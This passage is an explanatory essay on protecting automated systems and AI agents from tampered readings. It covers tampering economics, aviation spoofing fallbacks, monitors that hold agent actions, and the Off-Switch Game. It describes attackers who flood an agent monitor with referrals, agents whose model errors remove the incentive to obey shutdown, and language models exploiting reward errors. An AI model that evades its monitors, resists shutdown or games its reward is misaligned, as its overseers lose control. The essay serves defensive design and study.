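Comparing new readings with earlier ones helps less against an attacker who keeps making small changes, because each false reading that is accepted becomes part of the record used to judge the next. An idealised attacker of this kind could cause false alarms in 63.8 per cent of healthy cases, and the monitor never detected the attack before it did harm. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest comparing new readings with the last state that a person verified, but they haven't tested this.

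### When does tampering pay?

The chance of tampering isn't a fixed failure rate like that of a worn-out part. It depends on what someone could gain. For a tamperer who weighs costs and benefits, tampering pays when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt + chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a false temperature reading would win someone $21,000, about as much as the larger of the suspicious bets in Paris, and the attempt has a 50% chance of success. The expected gain is $10,500. If the attempt costs $500 and carries a 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty, the expected cost is $5,500, which leaves an expected profit of $5,000.

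*Capping the stakes* reduces the gain from tampering. If winnings are limited to $10,000, the expected gain falls to $5,000 and tampering no longer pays. But the cap has to cover everything that depends on the reading, including other accounts and markets. Repetition also weakens the cap, since a limit of $100 on each five-minute contract still allows winnings of $28,800 a day.

*Lengthening the measurement period* mainly reduces the chance that tampering succeeds, as it seems to have done for bitcoin contracts. If that chance fell from a half to a quarter, the expected gain would be $5,250, slightly less than the cost. A tamperer could falsify the reading for longer, but this usually costs more and gives other people more time to notice. For someone who has taken over the data feed, the extra cost may be almost nothing.

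*Protecting the sensor* makes tampering more expensive and can make detection more likely. If a camera raised the chance of being caught to one in four, the expected cost of an attempt would be $13,000. The camera wouldn't help against traders who manipulate a price, because they never touch a sensor.

*Protection of Information*, a set of notes on security principles, calls this approach "work factor", which means making a break-in expensive enough to deter intruders. It works best against people who want money from the system itself. A designer can't easily estimate what a false position is worth to an army, or deter the army with a fine. The test also has to account for every use of the reading. The Paris station served pilots and insurers as well as bettors, so a cap on bets would not have removed every reason to falsify its data.

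### What to do when sources disagree

A system also needs a *fallback*, a behaviour chosen in advance for when readings are missing or contradict each other. For example, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns that crews get no cockpit alert showing whether they are experiencing jamming or spoofing. A fallback that depends on the right diagnosis could therefore fail.

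For time, the simplest fallback is to rely on a local oscillator. EASA recommends that crews compare satellite time with other time sources. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, from 2024, advises setting the aircraft's clock to its internal source, if possible, to protect the text link with controllers. A local clock remains usable for

allowed error ÷ drift rate

A quartz clock that starts out correct and drifts by nine seconds a day can support a rule with a one-minute tolerance for almost a week. That accuracy is ample for a change freeze but useless for ordering financial trades.

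EASA's recommended fallbacks for finding position include ground beacons and directions from controllers who can see the aircraft on radar. Before a flight, airlines should check that the backup equipment works and, if it replaces a system already out of order, that it doesn't itself depend on satellites. They should also plan fuel for longer approaches and for waiting in the air, since an aircraft can only use these fallbacks if the airline has paid for them beforehand.

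Switching off a suspect source can also be hard because more than one system may use it. According to the crew guidance, removing GPS from the flight management system protects only the position that system calculates. The terrain warning and weather radar may still use false positions.

An AI agent can slow down by separating actions it can undo from those it can't. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds an agent's actions until it has checked them. Changes to files can wait in a staging area, where the monitor can discard them before they affect anything outside. A message to an outsider can't be undone once sent, so the monitor has to delay it, and the agent has to stop if it needs the reply. If two clocks showed different dates and only one fell within a change freeze, the agent could still prepare and test its update in a copy of the system while a person found out the correct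 date.

IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency, announced in May that it had adopted a safety code for autonomous ships (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Under the *MASS Code*, which is voluntary for now, a ship that leaves the conditions it can safely handle should enter a predefined fallback state. Designers should assess the risks of each state, make sure it can be tested, and provide more than one if the risks require it. They should also plan for events that affect several systems at once, as a false satellite signal can. People must be able to intervene, with enough time and information to understand the situation before they take over.

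### Delay instead of error

A fallback gives an attacker a different target. Arunkumar and colleagues showed that an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could make their monitor refer 96.1 per cent of decisions to a person. For an agent making 1,000 decisions a day, referrals would rise from about 27 to 961. Although none of the agent's own decisions would be wrong, it would make only about 39 a day.

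This is usually better than a hidden error, because people notice the flood of referrals and can look for the cause. But the defence also depends on how those people respond. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) quotes a guide by the American aviation regulator that lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference on pilots. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms until people approve everything. If the attacker's aim is delay, the false alarms achieve it immediately. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, reports that interference has already forced some flights to reroute or divert.

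Stopping isn't always safe either. An aircraft in flight has to keep navigating even when it can't trust its position data. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico during military GPS jamming, and four people died. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), investigators' preliminary report found that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. The crash shows why losing a signal can't count as harmless, though it doesn't show that a particular fallback failed.

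A cautious reaction to a false reading can itself be dangerous. EASA reports that false terrain warnings, which take priority over alerts about nearby aircraft, have led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with controllers. For software agents, the risk is stopping partway through a task. Li and colleagues note that agents have no mechanism to ensure that either all the steps of a task take effect or none do. An agent that paused while moving a database could leave it unusable, so its fallback might have to be finishing the move or undoing it.

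### Agents that are unsure of their reward

The defences so far constrain an agent from outside. A designer can also make the agent itself uncertain about its reward, so that it has a reason to seek correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If U is the action's true value to the person and switching off is worth 0, then

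value of acting = average of U

value of letting the person decide = average of the larger of U and 0

For a robot considering an action with value U, the expected value of asking a person first is never lower than that of deciding alone, provided the person knows U and chooses correctly, because the person blocks the action whenever U is negative. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by asking.

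In the change freeze example, suppose deploying is worth 1 if the freeze is over and −100 if it isn't. After one reading that the freeze is over, deploying is worth about −16 on average, while asking someone who knows the date is worth 0.83. After two independent readings, deploying is worth about 0.77 and asking is worth 0.998. Asking is therefore still worthwhile if doing so reduces the value by less than about 0.23, even though the agent is 99.8 per cent sure the freeze is over.

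The argument fails if the person checks the same false clock, because they would approve the deployment. It also fails if the agent's model leaves out the possibility of tampering, because the agent has no reason to ask. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in an agent's model of its possible rewards can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, tests an agent that treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In simulated grids, a cautious version of this agent tended to avoid a dangerous terrain that had been absent when the designer chose the reward. An agent that took the reward literally had no reason to avoid that terrain. The experiments used a reward that the designer had specified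 badly, not one that somebody had falsified. The method might make a vehicle cautious when its readings look unfamiliar, but that caution would not protect it from a forged signal that looks ordinary.

Uncertainty also can't supply missing information, so it didn't protect the more careful learner in the worlds Everitt and colleagues constructed. Decoupled approval reduces the incentive to tamper without relying on the agent's uncertainty.

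Designers of language models can approximate uncertainty by training several reward models and distrusting answers on which the models disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that such groups made it harder for a language model to exploit errors in its reward, but didn't prevent it, because the reward models sometimes made the same mistakes. Groups whose members were trained separately from the start did better than groups whose members differed only in their final training.
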